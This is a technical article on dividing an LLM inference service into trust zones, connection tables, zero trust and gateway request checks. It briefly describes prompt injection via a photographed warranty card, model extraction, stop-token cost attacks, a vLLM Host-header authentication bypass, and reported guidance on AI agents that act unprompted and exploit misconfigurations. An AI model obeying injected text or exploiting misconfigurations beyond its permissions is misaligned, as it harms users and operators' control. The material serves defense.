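# Trust zones and perimeters for machine-learning inference: separating public endpoints, model servers, training and storage

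## The pipeline, its assets and its attackers

A machine-learning inference service runs a trained model on inputs that people send over a network and returns the model's outputs. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. The machines that handle strangers' requests therefore also hold the weights, the service's most valuable file. Operators manage this risk by dividing the service into trust zones, which are groups of systems that share one level of trust and one set of rules about who may connect to them. The edge of a zone is its perimeter. A trust boundary is any line between parties or systems that do not trust each other, where something has to check the data and requests that cross.

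Suppose a company runs a support assistant on its website, where customers type questions and attach photographs. The company trained the model itself. The model has 70 billion parameters, so its weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. The company rents its machines from a cloud provider and occasionally retrains the model on past customer conversations.

### From the browser to the model and back

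A customer logs in, attaches a photograph of a broken kettle and asks for a refund. The browser opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, the public-facing proxy that authenticates, checks and limits requests. The encryption usually ends there because the gateway has to read a request to route it. According to *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the gateway normally then adds verified information about the client, removes anything that should not travel further inside, and forwards the request to the right internal program. It usually does not forward the customer's own access token, because that token is meant only for access from outside.

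Application code then assembles the prompt from the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), the conversation so far, the new message and the photograph. The prompt goes to an inference server, the machine and software that hold the weights in memory. The server splits the prompt into tokens, which are small units such as word fragments, and then works in two phases. *PTStore (Prefix Tensor Store)* (2026) describes both. In the prefill phase, the server processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode phase, it appends that token to the text, computes the next one, and repeats until it reaches a length limit or a special stop token. The reply travels back through the gateway to the browser.

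Customers don't see the rest of the pipeline. Object storage holds the weights, and each inference server loads a copy when it starts. A log store keeps the conversations. Retraining jobs run on separate machines, where they read old conversations and the current weights and write a new version of the weights back to storage. Engineers start, scale and update all of this through the control plane, a set of interfaces separate from the ones that serve users. Customers can't connect to the training machines, but the text they type reaches those machines as training data and influences the next version of the model served to the public.

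### Subnets, rules, identities and storage

A subnet is a range of addresses in the company's own network. *Subnets for your VPC*, from the Amazon Web Services (AWS) manual, classifies subnets by their routes. A public subnet has a direct route to the internet, a private subnet has none, and an isolated subnet has no route to anything outside the company's virtual network. The gateway belongs in a public subnet and the inference servers in a private or isolated one. The internet can't reach machines in a private subnet directly, but AWS's *WKLD.10* explains that they can still send traffic out through an address translator, so an intruder who controls one may be able to send data out that way.

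Firewall rules determine which traffic may use the paths that routes create. An inbound rule in an AWS security group, a kind of virtual firewall, specifies a source, a range of ports and a protocol. For the inference servers, the company might write a single inbound rule that accepts TCP connections on port 8000 from the gateway. Someone has to write the rules because the filter that AWS attaches to every new subnet by default lets all traffic through in both directions.

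A firewall rule of this kind matches addresses and ports but does not establish which program is calling. For that, the company uses workload identities, which are credentials that give a program, rather than a person, access to other services. An inference server obtains one when it starts and presents it to the storage service, which looks up what that identity may do. The simplest form is a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it. Salowey and colleagues warn that a thief can reuse such a token elsewhere, and they prefer credentials tied to a private key, which the program must prove it holds. They also recommend giving credentials limited lifetimes and renewing them automatically.

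Object storage keeps files as named objects in containers called buckets, and programs fetch them with web requests instead of reading a local disk. AWS's *Access management* describes policies that attach to either a bucket or an identity and control who may do what. A rule can cover only the objects whose names begin with a given string, or prefix, according to AWS's *Access control in Amazon S3*. The company can therefore let inference servers read only the current weights and let retraining jobs write only to a folder for candidate models.

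### Why a language-model server is stateful and shared

Unlike an image classifier, which can discard a picture after labelling it, a language-model server keeps intermediate results for every token it has processed, so that it does not have to recompute the whole text for each new one. It stores them in the KV cache, named for the "keys" and "values" it holds. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), the cache for one request grows with the number of tokens times the number of layers times the width of the model, and across many requests it can reach tens of gigabytes. Suppose the company's model has 80 layers and, for each token, stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each layer, a common layout at this size. At 2 bytes per number, a token takes 2 × 1,024 × 80 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 2.6 GB, and thirty such conversations take nearly 80 GB.

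The server also mixes its customers' work. Under continuous batching, the scheduler adds new requests to a batch that is already running, so the same processor handles different customers' conversations together. The cache is stored in small blocks from a common pool, and requests that begin with the same text, such as the company's system prompt, can share blocks. *Vesta* (2026) describes production systems that move cache blocks to ordinary memory and to a remote store, from which any server in the cluster can fetch them. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), which examines a one-year record of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, reports that when load was high, the platform distributed one user's requests over many servers, and several of those servers ended up with copies of the same cached context.

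The kettle conversation therefore remains stored after the reply is sent, possibly in several places, and anyone drawing zones has to count the remote cache as a store of customer data. The conversation need not stay there long. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, 99% of reuse came within 15 minutes of the user's previous request. Much of that traffic was automated, and about half of repeat requests arrived within a tenth of a second. A company whose customers type by hand should therefore measure its own interval before setting an expiry time.

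### What the company can lose

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 studies on the security of language models delivered as services. It sorts the assets into six classes: the model, the application around it, user data, training data, the model's behavior, and service resources such as computing time.

The weights are the top priority for most owners. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies, calls them particularly critical because they embody the computing power, training data and algorithmic work that went into the model. A company cannot revoke a leaked copy of the weights as it could a leaked password. OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, from a security community that publishes open guidance, describes a less obvious risk. Attackers with their own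 copy can search for inputs that break the model without facing rate limits or monitoring, then use those inputs against the live assistant.

Application assets are the system prompt, the program logic and the definitions of any tools the model can use. If these leak, the harm is smaller, though a competitor could learn how the assistant works or a fraudster could learn the refund rules. If the company adds a document search, the search index becomes another asset, and it is easy to underrate. The index stores each text as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OWASP AI Exchange cites attacks that recovered 50–70% of the words from some vectors and reconstructed up to 92% of short texts exactly, so a leaked index may amount to a leak of the documents.

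User data is stored in more places than any other asset, appearing in the prompt, the cache, the logs and the training set. A leak exposes names, addresses and photographs of people's homes, and can legally require the company to notify regulators. Someone can also do harm by altering the training set, which changes how the next model behaves, and the company may not notice until after release.

The assistant's behavior is an asset that can't be protected by locking it away. If a customer talks the assistant into promising a refund against policy, no data has been stolen, but the company still has to honor the promise or explain why it won't. Service resources are another asset, and attackers can waste them. Zhou and colleagues describe prompts that keep a model from producing its stop token, so that it generates text up to the length limit and whoever pays for the request gets a larger bill.

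### Layers, boundaries and adversaries

Zhou and colleagues divide a model service into five layers. In the support assistant, the model supply layer consists of the stored weights, the training data and the retraining jobs. The inference runtime consists of the inference servers and their caches. The interface layer is the gateway, which also meters usage. Context assembly is the application code that builds the prompt. The output layer covers the reply and anything that people or programs do with it.

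The five trust boundaries separate parties with different interests. One runs between the client and the interface, here the customer's browser and the gateway. Another runs between tenants, the customers whose requests share a server. A boundary inside the prompt separates the company's instructions, the customer's message and third-party content, such as the text on a leaflet the customer photographed. The boundary between customer and provider exists because customers hand over their messages and cannot see what happens to them. The company is in the same position toward its cloud provider. The supply-chain boundary runs between the company and its outside sources of software, data and models, such as the developers of the library that decodes uploaded images.

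Unlike the other boundaries, the one inside the prompt has no enforcement point in current models. Instructions, questions and leaflet text all arrive as tokens in one sequence.

The survey's six classes of adversary differ in what they can reach, and the authors do not rank them by strength.

| Adversary | Means of access | Example in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Prompts and the answers to them | A customer sends thousands of questions to train a cheap imitation of the model |
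| Customization user | Fine-tuning data uploaded through the provider's interface | The company offers no such upload, but a customer stages conversations in the hope that retraining will pick them up |
| Content injector | Material that enters the prompt | A swindler prints instructions to the model on a fake warranty card, which an honest customer photographs |
| Side-channel observer | Timing on a shared server, or a view of encrypted traffic | A customer times replies to guess what another customer asked |
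| Provider or intermediary | Prompts, outputs and server settings | An administrator at the cloud provider reads conversations from memory |
| Supply-chain attacker | Training data, model files or the code that loads them | Someone hides code in a model file, and it runs when a server loads the file |

Researchers have studied these adversaries unevenly. The query-only user appears in 65 of the 120 studies, the supply-chain attacker in 5 and the customization user in 3, and the survey found no defense against the supply-chain attacker. These counts measure research attention, not danger. Of the 50 defenses in the survey, 30 work only if the model's operator installs them. The company can use these because, unlike most businesses that use language models, it operates its own.

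The table omits a familiar attacker, the intruder who breaks in through a stolen password or an unpatched server. Zhou and colleagues left out general cloud security, and they treat the provider, who runs the three lowest layers, as a single party. Their model therefore doesn't separate the gateway from the inference servers, or serving, storage and training from one another, so the company has to set those boundaries itself.

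### Infrastructure controls and model controls

Infrastructure controls limit who can reach a system, and model controls limit what a permitted request can obtain or cause. The same asset often needs both, as OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* shows with training data. An attacker can break into the database that holds the data, or can send a person's record to the trained model and infer from the details of the output whether that person was in the training set.

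Suppose an outsider finds an inference server's bearer token in an engineer's debugging output and presents it to the storage service from outside the company's network. The storage policy allows the server's identity to read the weights, so the service sends all 140 GB. Prompt filters and safety training can't prevent this because the outsider never contacts the gateway or the model. Tying the credential to a key, giving it a short lifetime, or accepting the identity only from the company's own network would have helped.

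Now suppose a customer with a valid account asks the assistant to complete a half-finished complaint letter, and the model, retrained on old conversations, fills in another customer's real address. Every infrastructure control worked as designed. The firewall passed an ordinary encrypted connection, the gateway recognized a paying customer, and the server ran a well-formed prompt. A firewall rule can't block this request without blocking all the others, because they look the same on the network. The remedies are to remove addresses from the conversations before retraining, or to check replies for personal data before sending them. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques, covers the extraction of private training data, and of the model itself, by this route.

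Whether a control counts as a model control or an infrastructure control depends on what it restricts, regardless of which machine it runs on. A cap on questions per account runs at the gateway but counts as a model control because it limits what a permitted user can extract. Infrastructure controls can also contain a failure of the model. If injected text causes the model to try to send data to an outside address, a rule against outbound connections stops the transfer. Model controls do much less to contain a failure of the infrastructure, since a thief who has the weights can run them without the company's filters and limits.

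Model controls are also harder to check. An engineer can test a firewall rule by trying the connection, but has to use judgment to decide whether permitted requests are abusive. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector on simulated user sessions, some of them malicious. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real trust-and-safety team would have. A company that grades its abuse detection by its own incident records could badly misjudge how well that detection works.

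## Drawing the zones and listing the permitted connections

An operator divides a service into zones in four steps: list the components, group them, block all connections between the groups, and then open the required ones one at a time. Blocking comes first so that a forgotten rule causes a fault that an engineer fixes, rather than leaving open a path that nobody notices until an intruder uses it.

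### Listing and grouping the components

The obvious entries for the support assistant are the gateway, the application code, the inference servers, the stored weights, the retraining jobs and the old conversations. Engineers more easily forget the remote KV cache, the backups, the program that issues workload identities, the repository from which servers download software, and the test copy of the model started last spring. A company that owns its hardware should also list the baseboard management controllers, small computers on each server's motherboard that can restart the server and replace its firmware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that these controllers run independently of the server's operating system and connect to a separate management network. The assistant runs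 on rented machines, so its cloud provider manages the controllers.

Components on the list can share a zone if the same parties can send them data and an intruder would gain the same things by taking them over. This gives the support assistant seven zones.

- The public edge contains the gateway and the application code that builds prompts. Anyone on the internet can send it data, and an intruder there could read customers' messages as they pass through.
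- The private inference zone contains the inference servers and the remote KV cache. Strangers' text and images reach it only through the gateway. It holds the current weights and recent conversations.
- Release storage is a bucket that holds the current weights, earlier versions and candidate models.
- The training zone contains the retraining machines. They hold weights and conversations while a job runs, and they run a good deal of third-party and experimental code.
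- Training-data storage is a bucket of conversations that the company has approved for retraining.
- The administration zone contains the deployment tools, the program that issues workload identities, a store of approved software, and workstations that engineers use for nothing else. An intruder there could reconfigure every other zone.
- The logs zone holds the original conversations and the records of who did what. An intruder could read the conversations and erase the evidence of a break-in.

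The website's login service stays outside the map. It gives each customer a signed token, and the gateway checks the signature with a public key from its own configuration, so it never has to call the login service.

Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center by function into only four zones: access, computing, data storage and management. Training and inference both fall in the computing zone. The company has good reason to separate them, because its inference servers receive input from strangers all day, while its retraining jobs read the whole archive of approved conversations. If both ran in one zone, an intruder who got into an inference server could try to reach the archive.

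### The connection table

The company starts by denying all traffic, in both directions, at the edge of every zone. It then uses design documents and traffic records to work out which connections the service needs. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023) says that organizations often don't know every request their programs make, and suggests starting from the requests that monitoring tools observe today. Someone has to review that list before it becomes policy, because it will include any connection that an intruder or a forgotten program is already making, and a week of records will miss a quarterly retraining job.

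In the table, the source is the zone where a connection starts, and the initiator is the program or person that opens it. Data can travel in the opposite direction. For example, an inference server opens a connection to release storage and receives the weights over it.

| Source | Destination | Initiator | Identity | Purpose | Still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Public edge | Customer's browser | Customer's login | Send questions and photographs | Every port except 443 |
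| Public edge | Inference | Gateway | Gateway | Send prompts on port 8000 | Loading or unloading models; the remote cache |
| Inference | Inference | Inference server | Inference | Read and write the remote cache | Access to the cache from other zones |
| Inference | Release storage | Inference server | Inference | Load the current weights | Writing; reading candidate models |
| Training | Training-data storage | Retraining job | Training | Read approved conversations | Changing or deleting them |
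| Training | Release storage | Retraining job | Training | Read the current weights; write a candidate | Changing the current weights |
| Administration | Release storage | Release program | Release | Make an approved candidate current | Approval by one engineer alone |
| Logs | Training-data storage | Export job | Export | Copy conversations without personal details | Copying unfiltered records |
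| Public edge, inference, training, administration | Logs | Each server | Its own | Add records | Editing or deleting records |
| Public edge, inference, training, logs | Administration | Each server | Its own | Renew credentials; fetch approved software | Every other service in the zone |
| Administration | Public edge, inference, training, logs | Engineer or deployment tool | Named engineer with a second login factor, or the tool's own | Configure and restart servers; read records | Administrator logins from any other zone |
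| Administration | Internet | Software store, deployment tools | Their own | Fetch updates from named vendors; call the cloud provider's management interface | Every other address |

Replies return over the connection that carried the request, so the gateway can answer a customer without permission to open new connections to the internet. The inference servers don't have that permission either, because they don't need the internet to answer a question. The two buckets appear in the list only as destinations, because they don't run any of the company's programs. The cloud provider delivers the buckets' access records to the logs zone.

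Each kind of program has its own identity, because a shared identity would have the permissions of every program that used it. In an outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) also suggests unique identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents.

The rows for the administration zone need the closest review. Four zones connect to it for credentials and software, so a flaw in the program that issues identities would give an intruder in any of them a way in. The company can reduce this risk by running that program and the software store on different machines from the deployment tools. An engineer in this zone can't read the training data directly, but one who controls storage policies could grant themselves access. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy institute, recommends treating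 the management network as the most privileged in the data center, because an intruder there can spread across a whole cluster.

### Ways to enforce a boundary

Firewall rules on a subnet apply to every machine in it, so a test machine that an engineer starts in the gateway's subnet can also reach port 8000 on the inference servers.

A cloud provider keeps permissions within an account, so an identity in one account can't use anything in another unless both accounts allow it. If the company puts training and its data in a second account, an engineer who grants an identity too much access in the serving account doesn't expose the training conversations.

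Object storage is normally reachable at a public internet address. A private storage endpoint gives it an address inside the company's network, but this protects little until the company also sets a bucket policy that rejects requests that arrive any other way. With both in place, someone who steals an inference server's bearer token can't use it to download the weights from outside. The company must also restrict which buckets the endpoint can reach. Otherwise an intruder on an inference server could copy the weights through the endpoint into their own bucket at the same provider.

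In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves who it is. Under mutual authentication, usually mutual TLS, both programs present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The receiving program can then restrict what each caller may do. In NIST's example, one service may call another only on port 443, and only to read from a single path. The company could let the gateway submit prompts but block it from the paths that load or unload a model. NIST accepts that checking identities on every request would slow a system too much, so the programs check when they open a connection. To limit the damage from a stale check, NIST advises closing connections when the certificate expires, or after as little as 15 to 30 minutes.

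| Method | Stops | Does not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet rules | Connections from machines in the wrong place | An intruder on a machine in the right place | Updating rules when programs move and addresses change |
| Separate cloud accounts | Mistakes and stolen administrator logins in the other account | Misuse of access that both accounts grant | Duplicate setup, and policies to maintain on both sides |
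| Private storage endpoint with a matching bucket policy | Stolen storage credentials used from outside | The same credentials used from inside | Endpoint charges in some cases; mistakes that lock out legitimate jobs |
| Mutual authentication | Callers inside the network without a valid identity; eavesdropping | An intruder who controls a program with a valid identity | Issuing certificates, and outages when renewal fails |

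For the support assistant, subnet rules belong at the edge of every zone that has servers, and private endpoints belong in front of both buckets. Mutual authentication matters most between the gateway and the inference servers, where customer traffic reaches the machines that hold the weights. Training and its data are worth putting in a second account. The logs are worth putting in a third, so that someone with a stolen administrator login for the serving account can't erase the record of using it.

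### When a small team can merge zones

A team of three engineers may not have time to maintain seven zones. They can merge two zones if an intruder who took over one would gain little more from the other. The training machines and training-data storage come closest to meeting this test, since retraining jobs already read the stored conversations. The added risk is that a job may be able to write to the archive as well as read it, in which case malicious code in that job can corrupt every later model as well as the one it is producing.

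Release storage can join the same zone if the storage policy still prevents retraining jobs from changing the current weights. Without that rule, malicious code in a training library could replace the model that customers use. The team can also merge logs with administration, since the same people use both, but anyone who takes over the merged zone can delete the logs of the attack. Write-once storage removes most of that risk, and the NSA and its partner agencies recommend it, particularly for logs.

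These mergers leave four zones. The gateway and the inference servers should stay apart even in the smallest deployment, because the gateway parses whatever strangers send. If it shares a machine with the model, a flaw in its parsing code can let an intruder take the weights. Separate identities are also worth keeping within a merged zone, because they take little configuration and preserve most of the storage restrictions in the connection table.

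### The dispute over perimeters

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no request is trusted just because of where it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), NIST's main document on the subject, states the principle as "Network location alone does not imply trust." The objection to perimeters is that an intruder who gets past one can move freely among the systems behind it. NIST compares the space behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed security and is considered trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have passed it. NIST therefore recommends making the area behind each checkpoint as small as possible and moving the checks closer to whatever they protect.

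Serving software often relies on the operator to provide a private network. The assistant's weights and thirty long conversations need nearly 220 GB of memory, more than most single AI processors have, so several processors share each copy of the model and exchange intermediate results for every token. Software that spreads a model over several machines often sends these results unencrypted and accepts them from any machine that can connect, partly because authenticating every exchange would slow every reply. Training clusters are also hard to protect internally. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, their internal traffic is so heavy that traditional segmentation and inspection lose much of their usefulness, and the networks that link the processors have no points at which to enforce a rule. The operator of such a cluster has to put the boundary around all of it.

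NIST's 2023 guidance recommends fairly broad network rules that rarely change, with more detailed identity rules on top. If engineers overlook a network path, the identity check can still refuse the caller. The guidance concludes that organizations can't currently rely on identity alone, partly because regulations and payment-card standards require network controls. NIST's 2020 document also warns that if a network is open to everyone and only identity checks protect the resources, an attacker can still map the network and flood it with traffic.

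Suppose an intruder gains control of the gateway. With network rules alone, the intruder can call any function on port 8000, including one that loads a different model. With identity rules alone, the intruder can connect to every machine in the company and try to exploit unpatched programs before they request a certificate. With both, the intruder can reach only the few services listed in the gateway's rows of the table, and can only submit prompts to the inference servers. The breach is still serious because the intruder can read customers' messages as they pass through the gateway.

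An inference server has the model's weights in its own memory, so zero trust does not prevent an attacker who compromises that server from stealing the model. Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust prevents model theft even if one component is compromised, which is plausible for the gateway but wrong for the inference server.

Zero trust is also less useful at the public edge. NIST excludes anonymous and consumer-facing services from its principles because an organization can't impose internal policies on outsiders. The company can require customers to log in, but it can't check their phones for missing updates as it might check an employee's laptop. The gateway therefore remains a traditional perimeter, and zero trust applies mainly to the connections behind it. In 2020 NIST expected most organizations to combine the two approaches.

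### What official guidance asks for

In their joint guidance of April 2024, NSA and its partners combine the two approaches. They ask operators to work out where the AI system fits within their existing network's security boundaries, protect those boundaries, set firewalls to pass only listed connections, and assume that a breach has already happened. Operators should keep weights in a separate, highly restricted enclave and inspect imported models in a secure development zone before anyone uses them. Administrators should work from dedicated workstations. Operators also need a way to cut all inbound connections to the model in a major incident, which the company can do with one rule at the public edge.

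The agencies wrote for organizations that run externally developed models on their own premises or in a private cloud. Most of the advice still applies to a company that trained its own model. The document contains no zone map or connection table, so operators have to produce their own.

Later publications have added to the 2024 guidance without replacing it. In May 2025 the agencies released *AI Data Security*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It recommends digital signatures on dataset updates and access rules based on data sensitivity, according to Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards*. In the support assistant, the export job could sign each batch of conversations and the retraining jobs could reject unsigned ones. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that still later guidance on AI supply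 chains refers readers back to the 2024 document.

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, and they recommend strict lists of allowed network destinations behind a monitored gateway. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but they would become more relevant to the company if it let the assistant act by itself, for example by issuing refunds.

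NIST is also developing control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security and privacy measures, to a particular kind of system. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on October 20, 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order had told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the new name doesn't limit the project to more advanced models.

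None of the overlays has reached a formal public draft. NIST proposes five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target to that fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project's website listed no such draft when NIST updated it in October. In January, NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

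The generative overlay fits the assistant best, since NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images and other content from prompts. The developer overlay would apply to the company's training. Neither has been outlined yet, so the outline of the predictive overlay is the best indication of what they might contain. It proposes controls for partitioning systems, isolating processes and testing defenses with simulated attacks. Under boundary protection, it also covers leaks of training data through normal use of the deployed model, which a firewall can't prevent.

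Organizations may adopt as much or as little of the overlays as they like. The four-zone design is still a draft, and NIST took comments on it until September 25, 2026, according to Guo and Tomlinson's publication notice. For now, the company can base its design on the finished documents, which are the two on zero trust and SP 800-53.

### Trying every forbidden connection

The connection table records which connections the engineers intended to permit. To find out what the network actually allows, they start a temporary machine in each of the five zones that run programs (the public edge, inference, training, administration and logs), with the same subnet, firewall rules and workload identity as the real servers there. They place a sixth machine on the internet.

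Each machine inside can try to connect to the six other zones and the internet, and the outside machine can try all seven zones. That makes 42 combinations. The table permits some traffic in 19 of them, and every attempt in the other 23 should fail.

| Test machine | Must fail to reach |
|---|---|
| Internet | Inference, release storage, training, training-data storage, administration, logs |
| Public edge | Internet, release storage, training, training-data storage |
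| Inference | Internet, public edge, training, training-data storage |
| Training | Internet, public edge, inference |
| Administration | Training-data storage |
| Logs | Internet, public edge, inference, release storage, training |

For the 19 partly open combinations, the machines try whatever the last column of the connection table forbids. For example, the one in the inference zone tries to read a candidate model and to write to the folder that holds the current weights. Engineers should test overwriting and deleting on a placeholder file, in case an attempt succeeds. They should also repeat the network tests over IPv6, because firewalls often have separate rules for it.

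Each machine should try its permitted connections as well, because a machine with a broken network connection would otherwise pass every check. A timeout usually means that a firewall blocked the attempt. "Connection refused" usually means that the attempt reached the other machine but no program was listening, so the path is open to any program started there later.

When two controls protect the same path, one can hide a fault in the other. The firewall in front of the inference servers might allow every connection, and the test would still pass because mutual authentication refused the caller. Engineers should therefore test each control separately, using a valid identity from the wrong place and an invalid identity from the right place. The outside machine should try to download the weights with a working inference credential, as a thief would. Without a credential, it would be refused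 whether or not the bucket policy checks where requests come from.

The whole set can run automatically before launch, after every change to the rules, and on a schedule. The October 2026 practices include similar checks for AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to test controls before deployment and, after an incident, to confirm that network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. They also suggest canaries, decoys that reveal unauthorized access. The company could put a fake weights file in release storage and raise an alert whenever anyone reads it.

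NSA and its partners also recommend hiring outside experts for penetration tests. Outsiders may try routes that the people who wrote the table never considered, such as through a forgotten test server that was never assigned to a zone. When a forbidden connection succeeds, the engineers should either close it or add it to the table with a reason and a named owner, then run all the tests again.

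## Checking requests at the public endpoint

The firewall lets strangers reach port 443 on the public edge, so the gateway has to inspect each request they send.

### The order of checks

The customer's message about the broken kettle arrives as a web request with a path, headers, and a body containing text and a photograph. The gateway handles it in seven steps.

1. It authenticates the customer by checking the signature and expiry date on the login token.
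2. It compares the path with a short allowlist. The support assistant needs only one entry, which the company might call `/chat`. Every other path gets a "not found" reply.
3. It validates the fields. The body may contain a conversation number, a message, and a photograph in JPEG or PNG format. The gateway rejects any other field, and it rejects a web address in place of the photograph, because an attacker could use one to make the server fetch internal pages.
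4. It limits sizes, including the length of the message and the number of pixels in the photograph.
5. It deducts the request from the customer's quota. Quotas protect computing time and also slow attempts to copy the model through its answers.
6. It logs the account, time, path, sizes and decision, but not the login token, which a reader of the log could reuse.
7. It forwards the request to the application code.

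In practice, the steps overlap a little. The gateway must limit total bytes and waiting time from the moment a connection opens, or people without accounts could tie it up. It should also log the requests it refuses. Some operators add a content classifier before the last step.

The application code then writes a new request for the inference server instead of passing on the customer's, and sets the path, headers and model options itself. Copying the customer's headers can create a vulnerability. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists one in a server that ranked documents. The server stored each query under a request number taken from the caller's headers, so an attacker who reused another customer's number could replace that customer's query.

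A company that sells direct access to its model can't easily discard the caller's options, because developers expect to set many of them. It has to list the permitted fields and set an allowed range for each.

### What vLLM's API key leaves open

Operators of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, can set an API key, a secret string that callers must send with each request. According to the project's *Security* guide, the key protects paths that begin with `/v1` or a few similar prefixes. The server answers many other paths on the same port without a key.

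| Path | What a caller without a key can do |
|---|---|
| `/invocations` | Run the model, just as through the protected paths |
| `/tokenize` | Make the server process text or media without generating a reply |
| `/pause` | Stop the server from generating replies |
| `/abort_requests` | Cancel replies in progress |
| `/update_weights` | Change the weights of the running model |

The `/invocations` path exists for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's model-hosting service. Anyone who can reach the port can use the model through this path without the key, so the key offers almost no protection.

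Operators can open further gaps by turning on optional features. A development mode adds `/collective_rpc`, which lets callers run arbitrary functions inside the engine. A second interface, on its own port, has no authentication or encryption. Plugins can add paths, and those outside the protected prefixes need no key unless the plugin checks for one. The vLLM project advises operators not to rely on the key alone, and to put the server behind a reverse proxy that passes only listed paths. A reverse proxy receives requests on behalf of another server, as the gateway does.

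The key check has also been vulnerable on the paths it does cover. Older versions compared the caller's key with the real one character by character, so a guess with more correct characters took slightly longer to reject. An attacker who measured those delays could work out the key, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025).

A more serious flaw involved the Host header, in which a caller names the site it wants. vLLM joined that name to the requested path to make a full address, then read the path back out of the address to decide whether the request needed a key. An attacker could request `/v1/chat/completions` with a host name ending in `/x?`. In the combined address, everything after the question mark counted as parameters, so the path appeared to be `/x`, which needs no key. The server still used the original path to choose which function to run, so the attacker got an answer from the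 model without a key.

CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) rates this flaw critical and lists version 0.22.0 as the first with a fix. Servers behind a proxy that follows web standards, such as nginx, were not vulnerable. The security firm X41 D-Sec found the flaw and traced it in its *Security Advisory* to Starlette, a Python library that many other web programs depend on.

One of those programs is LiteLLM, which companies use as a gateway in front of models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) explains that the same trick could, under specific conditions, open LiteLLM's management paths to callers who hadn't logged in. Most deployments weren't exposed because another layer in front of LiteLLM checked the Host header. Companies that use LiteLLM should therefore keep a conventional web proxy in front of it.

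An intruder who controls the gateway could still call `/update_weights`, because it uses the same port as prompts. To prevent this, the company can run a second small proxy on each inference server and set vLLM to accept connections only from its own machine. The proxy would pass only requests from the gateway to `/v1/chat/completions`.

Intel's OpenVINO Model Server leaves even more to the operator. According to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the server doesn't restrict access to its interfaces or encrypt their traffic, and the recommended setup places it behind a reverse proxy or load balancer that does both. Operators can set an optional key, but it covers only the text-generation paths, which begin with `/v3`. An operator of either product needs the same kind of gateway in front of it.

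### Small files that decode to gigabytes

A limit on upload size doesn't limit memory use, because many formats are compressed. PNG compression can shrink a single-color image by a factor of about 1,000, so one with 179 million pixels fits in less than a megabyte. Once decoded, an image of that size takes about 680 MB by vLLM's estimate.

Audio expands in a similar way, and an attacker can disguise its length. Software calculates a recording's length by dividing the number of samples by the sampling rate given in the file header. If an attacker writes a false, very high rate there, an hour of sound appears to last a few minutes. vLLM therefore limits both the apparent length and the memory that the decoded sound may take.

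The most extreme case is the sparse tensor, an array of numbers stored as only its nonzero entries and its declared dimensions. Some servers let callers send tensors of embeddings (the vectors a model normally computes from its input) in place of text. An attacker can declare an array of 10 million rows by 8,192 columns and include a single nonzero entry. The file is only a few hundred bytes, but the array expands to 164 GB when the server fills in the zeros at 2 bytes each.

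vLLM now checks the declared dimensions before it expands the array. Its default limits are as follows.

| Input | Default limit |
|---|---|
| One file downloaded from a web address | 256 MB |
| One decoded image | 178,956,970 pixels |
| One compressed audio file | 25 MB |
| Length of decoded audio | 600 seconds |
| Memory for decoded audio | 256 MiB |
| Memory for an expanded embedding | 2 GiB |

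These defaults are generous for a support assistant. Most phone photographs have 12 to 24 million pixels, so the company could set the limit at 25 million and shrink larger pictures in the browser. The gateway can read an image's width and height from the start of the file without decoding the rest. Customers have no reason to send audio or embeddings, so the gateway should reject both. In vLLM, setting the audio limits to 0 removes them instead of forbidding audio.

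OpenVINO rejects messages larger than 1 GB, which is about a hundred times the size of a large photograph, so here too the gateway needs its own, lower limit.

The gateway should enforce limits even where the inference server has its own, because server limits have often failed to cover every route. GitLab lists several cases from 2026. vLLM limited audio length in transcription requests but not in chat requests. It checked uploads against the 25 MB limit only after reading the whole file into memory. With certain video models, 74 extra bytes of settings in a request to `/tokenize` raised the server's peak memory from 2.3 to 13.6 GB.

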